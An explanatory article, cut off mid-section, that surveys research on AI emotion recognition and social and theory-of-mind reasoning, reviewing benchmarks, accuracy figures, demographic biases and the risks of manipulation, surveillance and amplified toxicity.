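# Machine social reasoning and the risks of manipulation, surveillance and amplified toxicity

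## What machine social reasoning is and which harms are feared from it

Machine social reasoning is an AI system's ability to infer people's emotions, intentions, beliefs, relationships or likely reactions from what they say, write or do. Researchers pursue it because machines increasingly interact with people. Robots help in homes and hospitals, chatbots hold long conversations, and tutoring software has to recognize when a pupil is confused. Some of the same researchers warn that the ability could be used to manipulate or monitor people, or to amplify hostile language.

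A one-minute video of an argument shows what the inference involves. A woman stands beside a man's desk and asks him why a report went out late. He answers that nobody gave him the figures, and she replies that she sent them on Monday. After a pause he says "fine" and turns back to his screen. His tight jaw suggests anger, and the flat, clipped "fine" suggests that he has given up on the argument without accepting her point. The words reveal the subject of the dispute and two accounts that cannot both be true. The woman is probably his manager, because she stands, asks and expects an answer. That guess affects how the rest is interpreted, since silence towards a manager may be caution, while silence towards a friend would be a snub. *SIV-Bench* (Kong, Zu and colleagues, 2025) is a test for AI models built around this dependence on relationships, using clips from TikTok and YouTube. The paper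 gives the example of a critical comment, which implies one state of mind in a mentor and another in a stranger.

A system might also infer from the same clip things that a camera can't record, such as that the man believes he is taking the blame for someone else's mistake, that he intends to complain, or that a joke now would make matters worse. Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to work out what another person believes, wants or intends.

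People interpret a social scene using what they already know as well as what is in the recording. For *Social Genome*, Mathur, Qian and colleagues (2025) asked people to watch 272 one-minute videos and explain, step by step, how they answered questions about them. The 1,486 explanations contain 5,777 steps. Of these, 44% refer to something visible, 27% to words and 17% to tone of voice, but 51% also draw on knowledge from outside the video, such as social norms. For example, a viewer has to know the gesture to recognize a raised arm as a triumphant "high five". An inference about a social scene can therefore be wrong even if the recording is complete.

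### Older emotion classifiers and multimodal models

Emotion recognition, the assignment of an emotional state to a person from signals such as face, voice, posture or words, is older than the systems that now try to interpret a whole scene. Its early tools were classifiers that took one kind of input and returned one label from a fixed list. *The Social Gaze of LLMs* (Liu, Rabbani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 176 research papers, describes vision programs that sorted faces by emotion, speech programs that mapped tone to emotional states and text programs that marked sentences as polite or impolite. Given the clip of the argument, a face classifier would return "anger" for the man but no information about managers, reports or Monday.

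A multimodal model is a large AI model that takes in images, video or sound as well as text. Most are built around a large language model, the kind of system that powers chatbots. An encoder turns the video frames into lists of numbers, and a connecting module converts those numbers into a form that the language model can process together with the words of a question. The model then answers in ordinary prose. In *Social Caption*, Mathur, Thumu and colleagues (2026) gave such models one-minute clips with a written prompt that asked for the mood of the scene, each person's expressions and gestures, the relationship between them, the balance of power and any conflict. They did not have to train a separate program for each item. A person who wants to analyse an argument needs the clip, a model and a page of instructions, so far more people can do this than could ever have built a classifier.

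A system described as "multimodal" may not give its language model any sound or images. In 171 of the 176 papers that Liu and colleagues reviewed, the core language model received text, and in 77 it received only text, because other software had already turned speech into transcripts and frames into captions. In a transcript, the man's "fine" reads as agreement. The *Social Caption* tests supplied one frame per second and a timestamped transcript, but no sound, since most of the open models could not accept it. Models may still describe sounds they cannot process. In the *Social Genome* experiments, Mathur and colleagues found that LongVA, a model that does not process audio, cited a woman's "tone suggesting frustration" after describing her face as dissatisfied.

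### Three harms and the routes to them

Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the person's capacity to reason. Showing Monday's email to the man in the video is persuasion without manipulation, but it is manipulation to wait until he is most afraid for his job and then press him to sign something.

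Surveillance is the systematic monitoring of people by someone able to act on the findings. It would include an employer using software to score the man's mood in every meeting, but not a colleague noticing that he is in a bad mood. Toxicity is language that insults, threatens, demeans or attacks people or groups. People can disagree sharply without it, as they do in the clip. Machines can amplify toxicity by producing more of it themselves or by showing people more of the toxic language that others write.

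Social reasoning can lead to these harms by three routes, and greater accuracy does something different on each.

A correct inference can be used against the person it describes. Suppose a system correctly concludes that a man is exhausted and resents his manager. His employer could use that to decide whom to dismiss, or a lender could time an offer for the evening when he is least likely to read the terms. Because the harm comes from how people use the inference, a more accurate system makes it worse.

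Someone can also act on a wrong inference. The system might label the man aggressive when he is only tired, and a security guard arrives. Kong and colleagues found patterns in the mistakes models make about relationships. Models often mistook a boss and an employee for colleagues, or a coach and a player for teammates. They also relied on stereotyped settings, treating a classroom as proof that two people were teacher and student. They labeled two friends wearing different teams' shirts as teammates. If the system missed a difference in rank in the argument, it would mistake a reprimand for a quarrel between equals.

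Accuracy helps here, but it depends on the ground truth, the label against which researchers score an answer. For one part of SIV-Bench, Kong and colleagues kept a question only if every human reviewer independently chose the same option, which then became the correct answer. This sensibly removes ambiguous items, but nobody collected the man's own account of his feelings, so a system can agree with every observer and still be wrong about him.

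On the remaining route, a system maximises a predicted reaction. Nobody needs to know what the man feels or to wish him ill. The system estimates how people will react to each of several messages or posts and selects the one it predicts will bring the most clicks, replies, purchases or further conversation. If the clip goes online and angry viewers reply most, a system that maximises replies will favour whatever makes viewers angry. Engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by the predicted chance that a user will react to them, is the familiar case. The fault lies in the choice of what to maximise, even if the predictions are excellent and the software does exactly what its operators set it to do.

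The remedies therefore differ. Better training data can reduce errors, but it doesn't protect an employee whose mood the software inferred correctly. Protecting him requires a limit on who may make or use the inference. Better data also doesn't fix a bad target, which somebody has to replace.

### Where the warnings come from

Much of the warning comes from people who build and test these abilities, in the short ethics or impact statements of their technical papers. They name manipulation most often. Leena Mathur of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues list it beside privacy and surveillance in *Social Genome*, and beside surveillance, toxicity and the amplification of social bias in *Social Caption*. Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026), who trained small language models on difficult theory-of-mind questions in text alone, mention possible misuse in "manipulative systems" as well as amplified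 bias in *Social-R1*. The ethics section of SIV-Bench, by Kong and colleagues, deals mainly with copyright and the privacy of the people in the clips. The paper also acknowledges the "dual-use nature" of social inference and advises against using it where the stakes are high, but it does not name manipulation, surveillance or toxicity. Of these four papers, only *Social Caption* mentions toxicity, in a single word with a citation.

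None of the four teams tested the harms they named. Their experiments score a model's answers about clips or stories, and on some multiple-choice tests the best models come close to ordinary viewers. A test of manipulation would need to give a person a message that draws on the model's inference and measure how it affected that person's judgement. For manipulation and surveillance, *Social Caption* cites a study of emotion AI in the workplace and an opinion survey that Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026) published as *When Should AI Read the Room?* An opinion survey can show that people are worried, but not whether they are right to worry. A risk statement in a benchmark paper is best taken as a hypothesis from people who know the technology well.

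In the same statements, researchers also explain why they do this work. Mathur and colleagues imagine a health-care agent that reasons about a patient's nonverbal behaviour so that doctors can support the patient better, and Wu and colleagues hope for gains in education, health care and assistive technology. Researchers already pursue some of these aims. In the review by Liu and colleagues, about 24% of the papers concerned health and well-being, including one on a system meant to reduce anxiety in autistic adolescents, and about 12% concerned education and training. Just under 6% concerned security and surveillance, such as detecting abnormal events in security footage. Surveillance is thus a declared purpose of a small part of this research as well as a feared misuse of the rest. Intended uses and feared misuses may rely on the same inference. For example, software that alerts a nurse to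 a patient's distress can run on the same model as software that alerts a manager to an employee's distress. The two differ in who receives the alert and what that person may do with it.

Many papers have no risk statement. Liu and colleagues searched four databases for work published between January 2021 and August 2025 and kept 176 papers on systems that combine a language model with visual or vocal cues. They coded the first 15 by hand, then used an AI model to code the others and corrected its output. Of the 176, 79 (45%) mention neither ethics nor risks. Another 22 mention a risk but report no steps taken against it. The remaining 75 report at least one safeguard that the researchers put in place.

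Those safeguards mostly address privacy. The reviewers counted 76 mentions of privacy risks that a paper had addressed with a concrete measure, such as blurring faces or processing data on the device, compared with five for manipulation and nine for hateful or toxic content. An omission in a paper does not show that its system is dangerous, and some of the 79 may describe work with little potential for harm. The figures do show that engineers have established habits for protecting privacy, such as masking faces in a dataset, but they have no comparable routine for checking what someone could do with a model's inferences from those faces.

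### What the public fears

The survey by Mathur and colleagues gives a first indication of how people outside the field see these concerns. In April 2026 they questioned 200 adults in the United States, recruited through the online platform Prolific. Participants first read a definition of social intelligence as the ability to recognise, understand and respond appropriately to human emotions and behaviour. 89% then said they had already dealt with an AI agent that seemed socially intelligent, and nearly all of them meant a chatbot. The sample is small and does not represent the country. Half of the participants used a chatbot every day, and the definition may have shaped what they counted as social intelligence.

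In response to an open question about risks or harms, 36.5% of respondents typed that they had no concerns, so these were deliberate answers rather than skipped questions. Data privacy, a category that included surveillance of personal data, and the fear that AI would reduce human connection each came up in 16.5% of answers. Overreliance came up in 14% and manipulation in 10%, or 20 people. No category for toxic language emerged. People tend to answer an open question with what comes to mind first, so the share who named each risk is probably lower than the share who would agree if asked about it directly.

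The participants' choices are more informative than their list of worries. Each person rated 12 scenarios, which paired a chatbot or one of two kinds of robot with four tasks: suggesting a break to someone overwhelmed with work, reporting an elderly parent's fall, directing a confused visitor in a hospital, and monitoring a patient's emotional state to alert the care team to severe distress. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants rated how glad they were that the service existed for others 0.20 higher on average than how willing they were to seek it out themselves, and the gap appeared in every scenario. Mathur and colleagues had told participants to assume that the agent performed at least as well as an average human, so doubts about accuracy should explain little of the reluctance. It fits a worry about what others might do with correct inferences at least as well as a worry about mistakes.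 However, the survey did not ask for reasons, and it included no version of the services without AI, so some people may not want anyone, human or machine, to monitor their mood.

Participants distinguished most clearly between data collected while they interacted with a home robot and data collected continuously. The researchers asked which data they would let the robot use and store, varying whether it ran autonomously or under a remote human operator and whether it kept the data locally or in the cloud. Between 42% and 76.5% would allow it to use speech or video during an interaction. Between 4.5% and 23% would allow continuous recording, which systematic monitoring depends on. The lowest figure was for continuous video from a remotely operated robot with cloud storage.

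## Reading emotions from faces and voices

An emotion-recognition system takes in a recording and produces a label, such as "anger", or a score for how intense an emotion is. Five steps lead from the person in front of the camera to someone's action: capture, detection, measurement, labelling and decision. Information can be lost at each step. The man who said "fine" and turned back to his screen is again a useful example.

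A camera or microphone records the man, and later steps cannot recover what it misses. In *Face Is Not All You Need*, Jia, Xue and colleagues (2026) list the usual causes of missing data: something covers the face, the light changes, a sensor fails or the network drops part of the signal. Software then detects the face in each frame and crops it, or picks out the stretches of sound that contain speech. A tight crop removes the woman standing beside the desk, who is most of the reason for his expression.

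The software next measures features of the face or voice. For faces, many systems use the Facial Action Coding System, in which psychologists describe an expression as a combination of numbered muscle movements called action units. Unit 1 raises the inner brows, for example, and unit 2 the outer brows. For voices, common features are pitch, loudness, speed and voice quality. These measurements can be coarse. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a study of people in North America, Europe and Japan, used software to analyze 45,231 videos of people's reactions. The software cropped the face once per second, scored 36 movements of the face and head, and averaged each score over the whole video. This method can miss a half-second grimace that falls between two frames, and averaging dilutes any brief expression it does capture.

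The system computes a label or score from the features. A rule or a person then turns that output into a decision, for instance by alerting a manager whenever the anger score passes 0.7. A lower threshold misses fewer angry people but flags more calm ones. Accuracy tests usually evaluate only the system's output, not the decisions based on it.

### Training a classifier or asking a model

To build a classifier, developers collect thousands of labelled faces and adjust a neural network until its outputs match the labels. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two drawbacks: a classifier gives no reasons, and developers often have to train a new one for each collection of images because the collections differ so much.

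With a multimodal model, the user writes an instruction instead. Licht (2026), in *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs*, gave models a video, a definition of emotional arousal (the intensity with which a speaker expresses emotion) and a scale from 1 to 9. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so Licht could read the probabilities of all nine digits and average the digits, weighted by those probabilities:

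score = (1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + … + 9·p₉) / (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₉)

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.2 to 5, 0.5 to 6 and 0.3 to 7, the score is their weighted average, 6.1. A printed "6" would leave out the possibilities of 5 and 7.

The wording of the question and the way researchers read the answer can matter as much as the choice of model. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a benchmark of 2,500 computer-generated portraits that four psychology experts had rated for 40 emotions. The benchmark's standard prompt required exactly 25 emotions for every face, so a model that detected three had to list 22 it had not detected. The study measured agreement with the experts on the five emotions they agreed on most, using a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.001 with the standard prompt and 0.432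 with another prompt, which set no number.

The researchers then tested eleven smaller open models in two ways. When the models wrote out a list of emotions, they averaged 0.425, somewhat below the 0.468 agreement between two experts. When the researchers instead asked one yes-or-no question per emotion and measured the probability of "yes", the same models averaged 0.553 on the same faces. A published accuracy figure therefore depends on both the model and how it was questioned, and a poor score may be due to the question.

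Training models specifically to recognise emotions still helps. Zhang and colleagues trained a fairly small model on up to 360,000 labelled faces, and it beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at naming expressions. In *EmoS* (2026), a benchmark of emotion recognition, training raised a Qwen-3 model's accuracy from 58.0% to 70.3% on 800 samples with high-confidence labels. Gemini 3, without such training, scored 61.1%. The trained model found more of the emotions that were present but also reported more that were not, which is a bad trade-off if each report sets off an alert.

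### What counts as the right answer

The benchmark scores models against experts' judgments of what the faces express, because the portraits are computer-generated and there are no real people whose feelings could be checked. The experts often disagreed. Across all 40 emotions their agreement was only 0.202, and for one portrait an expert gave relief the maximum score of 7 while two others marked it absent.

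Researchers take ground-truth emotion labels from observers, actors or the people recorded, and these sources measure different things. Observers label how a person looks to them. Actors pose the emotion a director asked for. Self-reports record what people say they felt, which is closest to what a doctor or an employer wants to know, though some people can't name their feelings and others have good reason to hide them from an employer.

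If everyone who watched the office clip saw anger where the man felt shame, more labels from similar observers would not expose the mistake, because those observers would make it too. In *Faking It Isn't Making It*, Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) argue that research on faces has long confused how people produce expressions, how well others can tell the feeling behind them, and how others respond to their appearance alone with one another. They trace this confusion to the idea that a face directly displays what a person feels.

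### The scientific objection

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) makes the most influential case against reading emotions from faces. It reviews the evidence for what it calls the common view, that a scowl signals anger, a smile signals happiness, and so on for six emotions. For this view to hold, facial expressions would have to be reliable, meaning people usually make the face when they feel the emotion, and specific, meaning they seldom make it otherwise. Both would have to be true across situations and cultures.

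There is only weak evidence that people reliably make the expected face when they feel an emotion. Barrett and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, in which the expected face appeared in 19% of emotional episodes on average, and in 15% to 25% for individual emotions. This is more often than chance would predict, but a system that relied on the expected face would miss most of the episodes.

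Specificity is largely unknown, because most studies don't report how often people make the expression without feeling the emotion. The cases that researchers have examined are discouraging. Psychologists have long treated one kind of smile, which lifts the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, as the mark of real happiness. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 fighters in one study and 25 of 119 in the other smiled this way. Interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

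The review also found that people produce the textbook faces more consistently when they pose than when they feel the emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios and found that even actors produced moderately reliable and specific faces for only three of 13 emotions: fear, happiness and surprise. A classifier trained on posed pictures can therefore do well on other posed pictures but badly on footage from an office camera. Barrett and colleagues concluded that commercial products detect facial movements rather than emotions, and that it was premature to use them to decide what people feel.

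### Two replies

Some psychologists disagree about how to interpret the results. A later meta-analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021), again tested whether six emotions occur together with their predicted faces. It reported an average effect of only .13 for studies that coded full expressions. A published comment, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), drew the opposite conclusion from the same analyses. It called the association substantial and larger than 76% of the pooled effects reported in personality and social psychology.

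Both sides can be right because they apply different standards. Across the 47 studies that Barrett and colleagues cite, the average correlation between the intensity of a facial expression and a measure of the emotion was .32. That is respectable for social psychology, and it supports the theory that faces and feelings are connected. But it accounts for about 10% of the variation between cases, which is far too little for an employer to infer what one worker feels.

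The other reply is that researchers should stop looking at the face alone. Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro defend basic emotion theory, which holds that certain emotions have characteristic signals. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, they accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and they want to study gaze, voice, head and body movements, and touch alongside the face. Barrett and colleagues also suggest that facial movements might become informative if researchers measured them together with the situation and the person's history. So neither camp supports a system that labels a person's emotion from an isolated image of their face.

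Jia and colleagues tested whether additional signals help current models recognize emotions. They divided 2,000 video clips into seven groups, left one group intact, and removed facial detail, the whole picture, the sound or some combination of these from the others. They then asked models to choose among seven emotion labels and scored the answers with F1, a measure out of 100 that falls when a model misses cases or applies a label wrongly. Sound evidently helps when the face is hard to see. On clips with blurred facial detail, Gemini 3.1 Flash scored 49.8 with sound and 37.3 without it, and one version of Qwen3.5 scored 46.8 and 30.8.

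However, more information did not always produce better answers. GPT-5 mini scored 24.1 on complete clips and 48.8 on clips with no picture. The groups contained different clips, which may explain part of the difference, but a gap that large suggests the model handled the video badly. Observers also use the situation when they label a clip, so a model that does the same will agree with them more often. That agreement does not prove that the model can read a person's emotions, because it may be assuming, for example, that everyone at a funeral is sad.

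### Recent scores for faces, voices and video

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest test of still faces. They gave 20 multimodal models 11,072 images from four established collections and asked them to pick the expression on each face from a list of seven or eight, so guessing would succeed about 13% of the time. Some models exceeded 70% on the two easier collections, with a best score of 79%, but the best scores on the two harder ones were only about 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest overall accuracy, 61.6%.

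The averages hide large differences between emotions. Most models scored above 80% on happiness, but almost all failed on contempt. Six scored zero on contempt, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 20.5%. GPT-4o and GPT-5 got only about 23% of all images right, mainly because they tended to answer "neutral" when a picture was blurry. Given the results of Hallmen and colleagues, it would be worth testing whether a different prompt changes this.

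Licht tested how well models rate emotion in acted clips and real speeches. In the acted clips, 24 actors each speak one of two short sentences, such as "Dogs are sitting by the door", with different emotions and intensities. Ten people had rated the intensity of each clip. The real speeches come from question time in the Canadian House of Commons, where speakers may not face the camera and other people make noise. On the actors, the best model, Qwen 3 Omni, reached a correlation of 0.715 with the average human rating, close to the reliability of the human raters. On the politicians, the best result was 0.456, from Gemini 3 Flash. Licht masked the background and cleaned up the sound, but this brought no consistent improvement, so poor recording quality does not fully explain the lower score.

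The parliamentary data also show that sound and picture matter for judging intensity. One group of people rated transcripts and another rated videos of the same speeches. Their average ratings correlated at 0.71 for how positive or negative a speech was, but at only 0.12 for arousal. A system that receives only a transcript is likely to miss most of what makes a speech seem intense to viewers.

These scores come from models of different ages. Zhang and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, while Licht's best performers date from late 2025. Jia and colleagues used several 2026 models, mostly the smaller and cheaper versions, and none exceeded an overall F1 of 46.6. These models did worst on disgust, identifying between 5% and 21% of cases correctly. None of the tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may well score higher, though higher scores would still only mean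 closer agreement with observers.

### Differences by gender, language, ethnicity and culture

Errors differ between men and women, in ways that vary by model. Licht found that all five models in the main comparison underestimated the intensity of the actors' emotions. Four of them underestimated men clearly more than women, by 0.011 to 0.080 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the parliamentary clips, four models scored women's emotional arousal higher than men's, relative to human ratings, by 0.024 to 0.034, while Qwen 2.5 Omni scored men's higher by 0.039.

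The human raters had already scored female actors about 0.055 higher than male actors. The women may have acted with more intensity, or the raters may have expected them to. If the raters were biased, a model that shifts women's scores even higher adds to that bias.

*ERM-MinMaxGAP* (Pang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested five existing speech models on emotion recognition in acted dialogue in English, Japanese and German. The difference in accuracy between male and female speakers ranged from zero to almost 8 percentage points, depending on the model, the language and whether the model also received a transcript. Adding the transcript often raised accuracy, but it narrowed the gender gap for some models and widened it for others.

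Language could matter more than gender. Kimi-Audio correctly identified 55% of emotions from speech alone in English and 27% in Japanese. English was generally the easiest language, but Voxtral Mini did better in Japanese (49%) than in English (39%). The Japanese and German lines kept the emotion labels of the English originals, so a few apparent errors may come from labels that no longer fitted the performance.

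A test on text found almost no gender difference. Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, took 1,000 written descriptions of people in photographs, swapped the gender words and asked six language models which of 26 emotions the person felt. I count only four differences that are statistically significant at the usual threshold in 155 comparisons between men and women, fewer than the roughly eight expected by chance.

 

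That result does not contradict the others. A written description conveys gender in a single word, while a recording also includes differences in pitch, face and manner. The researchers also compared only the total counts of each label, so changes in the labels for individual descriptions could cancel out.

There is less evidence on ethnicity, and some of it doesn't test faces or voices. In *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 405B written scenarios and asked it to name the emotion from the viewpoint of someone from a given group. The model was less accurate when it answered as a Black person than as a white person, and less accurate still as a low-income Black woman. When it answered as an Asian person, it tended to label anger, fear and sadness as "shame". These results show stereotypes in the model,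 but they don't measure how often a system misreads the face or voice of a real Black or Asian person.

The evidence suggests that facial expressions have partly the same meanings across cultures. In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, tens of thousands of people in six countries mimicked facial expressions and reported what the expressions meant to them. The researchers identified 28 dimensions of expression, whose meanings were 63% the same across the countries. The differences can matter greatly. Barrett and colleagues cite research in which Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpreted the wide-eyed, gasping face that Western textbooks label "fear" as a threat.

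### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when it looks for something uncommon. In a hypothetical company of 1,000 workers, 50 (5%) are in distress. The company's detector flags 80% of distressed workers (its sensitivity) and does not flag 80% of the others (its specificity). It therefore flags 40 workers who are in distress and 190 who are not.

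| | Distressed | Not distressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The detector flags 230 people, of whom 40 are distressed. About 17% of its flags are right, although a salesperson could truthfully call it 80% accurate. False alarms outnumber correct flags because the 950 workers who are fine far outnumber those who are distressed. Specificity would have to rise to about 96%, with sensitivity unchanged, for half the flags to be right.

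Daily use makes matters worse. If the errors were independent from day to day, about two thirds of the workers who are fine would receive at least one false flag in a five-day week. In practice the errors would probably cluster on the same people, such as someone whose resting face looks sad or whose accent the software handles badly. Fewer workers would then receive false flags, but those who did would receive them repeatedly, which a manager could easily mistake for confirmation.

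The calculation depends heavily on specificity, which most studies of facial expression don't report. The 80% figures are also generous assumptions, since none of the accuracy tests above compared a model's answers with workers' own reports of distress. A buyer would need to know how often the system flags people who say they are fine, measured in a workplace like the buyer's own.

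## Inferring intentions, relationships and private traits

Someone who wanted to put pressure on the man in the office argument would gain more from knowing why he gave up, whether he means to complain and how much power the woman has over him than from an anger score. Researchers test whether models can infer such things by showing them a scene or a written story and asking questions with fixed answers. Models can also infer facts about people from what those people type alone.

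### Questions about a one-minute scene

Social-IQ 2.0 is a collection of one-minute videos of people interacting, with questions such as why an audience is laughing. In *Social Caption*, Mathur and colleagues tested models on 145 of these videos and 943 questions. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score 25% on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.08% when it received the dialogue as a transcript and 79.20% when it received only the pictures. People with no special training score about 85%.

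Qwen2-7B, a small language model that cannot process images, answered 64.64% of the questions correctly when given the questions and transcripts. That is roughly 70% of the way from guessing to the best score.

Several things contribute to that figure. Dialogue contains evidence about what people want, and a language model has also learned from its training how bosses, couples and audiences usually behave. Some wrong options may look implausible even to someone who hasn't watched the clip. Mathur and colleagues did not test the questions without the transcript, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the dialogue from that of general expectations about how people behave.

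Adding video does not always help. LongVA, which uses the same language model but also processes the images, scored 65.43%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Qwen2-VL, which treats video as a continuous stream rather than a set of stills, reached 72.02%. For questions like these, a transcript of a phone call already reveals a lot.

Someone using a model to spy on a colleague has no list of four answers to give it. Mathur and colleagues therefore also had models describe 50 of the scenes in their own words, and human raters scored each description on six scales, for a total between 6 and 30. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 26.14. A model can do fairly well on the multiple-choice questions and still be almost useless for spying. Qwen2.5-Omni answered 68.42% of those questions correctly, but its descriptions averaged 14.84, and only 8.91 when it had to pick out what mattered for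 a particular question.

Kong and colleagues deliberately made SIV-Bench hard by discarding every machine-written question that three commercial models all answered correctly and having people write new ones to fill the gaps. Gemini 2.5 Pro again did best on the resulting 5,455 questions about 2,792 clips, scoring 62.40% with subtitles. Guessing among the five options would give 20%. The model scored 85.41% on visible matters such as clothing and surroundings, 61.54% on what would happen next or would have happened in other circumstances, and 54.85% on emotions, intentions, attitudes and relationships. Because of the filtering, the gap between 62% here and 82% on Social-IQ is due more to the choice of questions than to the model.

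Both sets of results stop at models from 2025. On Social-IQ, newer models have little ground left to gain before they match ordinary viewers.

### What a character doesn't know

Many theory-of-mind tests involve a character who misses something. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) uses the story of Noor, who fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer. While she is busy, a coworker swaps it for almond milk, and the reader has to predict what she will do. Because Noor missed the swap, a reader who tracks her beliefs expects her to make the latte with the almond milk, though someone who tracks only the milk may expect her to fetch more oat milk. Harder tests add another layer of belief, such as what the coworker thinks Noor believes.

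Models do well on easier tests of social reasoning. Wu and colleagues report that two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, answered 87% to 88% of questions correctly on an existing test. They then built ToMBench-Hard, a set of 800 expert-checked questions. The right answer often depends on a change that one character could not see, and matching words between the story and the options doesn't help. Both models scored below 61% on this set, while human experts scored just under 90%.

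### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

Wu and colleagues blame a habit they call answer-driven backfilling: a model settles on an option and then composes an argument for it. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, does little to discourage this, because a lucky guess earns as much as a sound inference. Their training method, Social-R1, scores the reasoning too:

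total reward = format × [2 × answer + τ × w × (structure + content)] × length

The answer score depends on whether the model picked the right option. GPT-4o scores the structure by judging whether the reasoning passes through four stages in order: noticing social cues, interpreting them, working out people's goals and choosing a response. Another model scores the content by checking whether evidence in the story supports each step. The factor τ scales the structure and content scores. The weight w starts at 1 and rises during training, so that reasoning counts for more once the model has learned to answer.

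The format and length scores multiply the rest of the reward, so a model that answers correctly but rambles can lose most of it. Once repeated word sequences exceed 10% of the text, the reward shrinks exponentially. At 20%, the model keeps e^(−0.8), or about 45%, of the reward. The model writes five attempts at each question, and training makes it more likely to produce attempts like those that beat the group's average.

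After training on 700 questions, a model with 4 billion parameters outscored the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on all eight tests, six of which came from outside the training material.

To build the content score, the researchers gave o3 the correct answers and had it write exemplary explanations. The checker therefore learned what good reasoning looks like from explanations written backwards from the answer, which is the habit Social-R1 is meant to break. It agreed with human experts on 87.5% of 200 test pairs, so it did learn something that people value, although experts can also mistake a fluent justification for a real inference.

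Oh and colleagues improved scores with a much cruder reward. Their models had to write an if-then rule before answering, for example that if Noor believes the pitcher holds oat milk, she will use it. The reward depended only on whether the output had the right format, including the word "if", and whether the answer was correct, so the rules did not have to be true. Across four tests these models averaged 74.2%, against 67.0% for models that learned to reason freely. When the researchers added the rules to the stories and gave them to GPT-4o-mini, rules from the larger models mostly raised its scores and rules from the smallest lowered them, which suggests that at least the larger models wrote rules with some useful content.

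### Predicting what someone will say next

A manipulator who can identify a person's state of mind still has to predict how that person will react. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested these two abilities separately on conversations between people in counselling, emotional support and persuasion.

In the inference task, a model reads about 200 words of a conversation and picks the best description of a speaker's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge or trust. Most of the 14 models got at least 80% right. In the forecasting task, the model receives only a description of the speaker's six mental states, without the conversation, and chooses which of four continuations fits them. For example, the description might say that a client wants to drink less, doubts that this is possible and has begun to trust the counsellor, and the model must pick that client's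 next exchange from four similar ones. Most models scored around 25%, the rate for guessing, or lower. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, at about 83%.

The study's design may explain part of the basic reasoning deficit that Yadav and colleagues see in the models. Models without built-in reasoning had to answer at once, and scores rose steadily as the researchers restored the conversation, which a real manipulator would have. The stark gap the paper describes between people and machines rests on an expert who answered all 20 questions correctly. A perfect score on so few questions is compatible with a true accuracy of about 83%, which is Gemini 3 Pro's level.

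Other researchers have tried to close the gap between inferring and predicting. In *Social World Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) first have a model rewrite a story, without seeing the question, as a structured record of what each person sees, does and thinks at each moment. A model then answers the question using both the story and the record. One of their tests, FANToM, uses conversations that people join and leave, so each person hears a different part. With the record, o1 answered every question about a conversation correctly in 62.3% of cases, up from 41.5% without it.

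The same team then had AI agents predict the other party's next move before choosing their own. This improved the results of most agents, by up to 18%, on SOTOPIA, a platform where agents act out social situations. It is unknown whether the method would work as well against people, but a salesperson or a fraudster would want to use it.

### Understanding or pattern matching

The drop in models' scores on ToMBench-Hard is good evidence that the easier tests overstate what models can do, since people had no such trouble with the hard questions. Wu and colleagues take it as proof that models rely on shortcuts, but a system that reasoned about beliefs and lost track of who had seen what would also fail on harder stories. Social-R1's gains also carried over to six other sets of questions, and Gemini 3 Pro picked the right continuation without any dialogue to work from. Shortcuts learned from one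 set of questions shouldn't produce either result.

These are all multiple-choice questions about short texts, so a shortcut may carry over as well. Evidence against a shortcut would be a model whose answers stay right when irrelevant details of a story change and shift when what a character can see changes. Wu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which trivial changes made strong models fail badly.

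The dispute matters less for misuse than it might seem. A scammer needs a correct guess about a lonely widower, and a model will produce one from learned patterns whenever he behaves as people in his position usually do. It will guess wrong about someone who doesn't, such as a worker who stays silent out of respect where most would do so out of resentment, and the wrong inference harms that person. Oh and colleagues warn both that higher scores are not evidence of reliable understanding and that better social reasoning could be used for manipulation. These warnings are compatible because a manipulator who loses almost nothing from failed attempts doesn't need a reliable method.

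### Private traits from ordinary text

Attribute inference means deducing facts a person did not state, such as age, health or location, from what they wrote or said. Here is an invented post:

> Third night shift in a row, so Dad's on the school run again. Fifteen years on the ward and my back knows it. Ate a cheese cob on the tram home and nearly slept past my stop.

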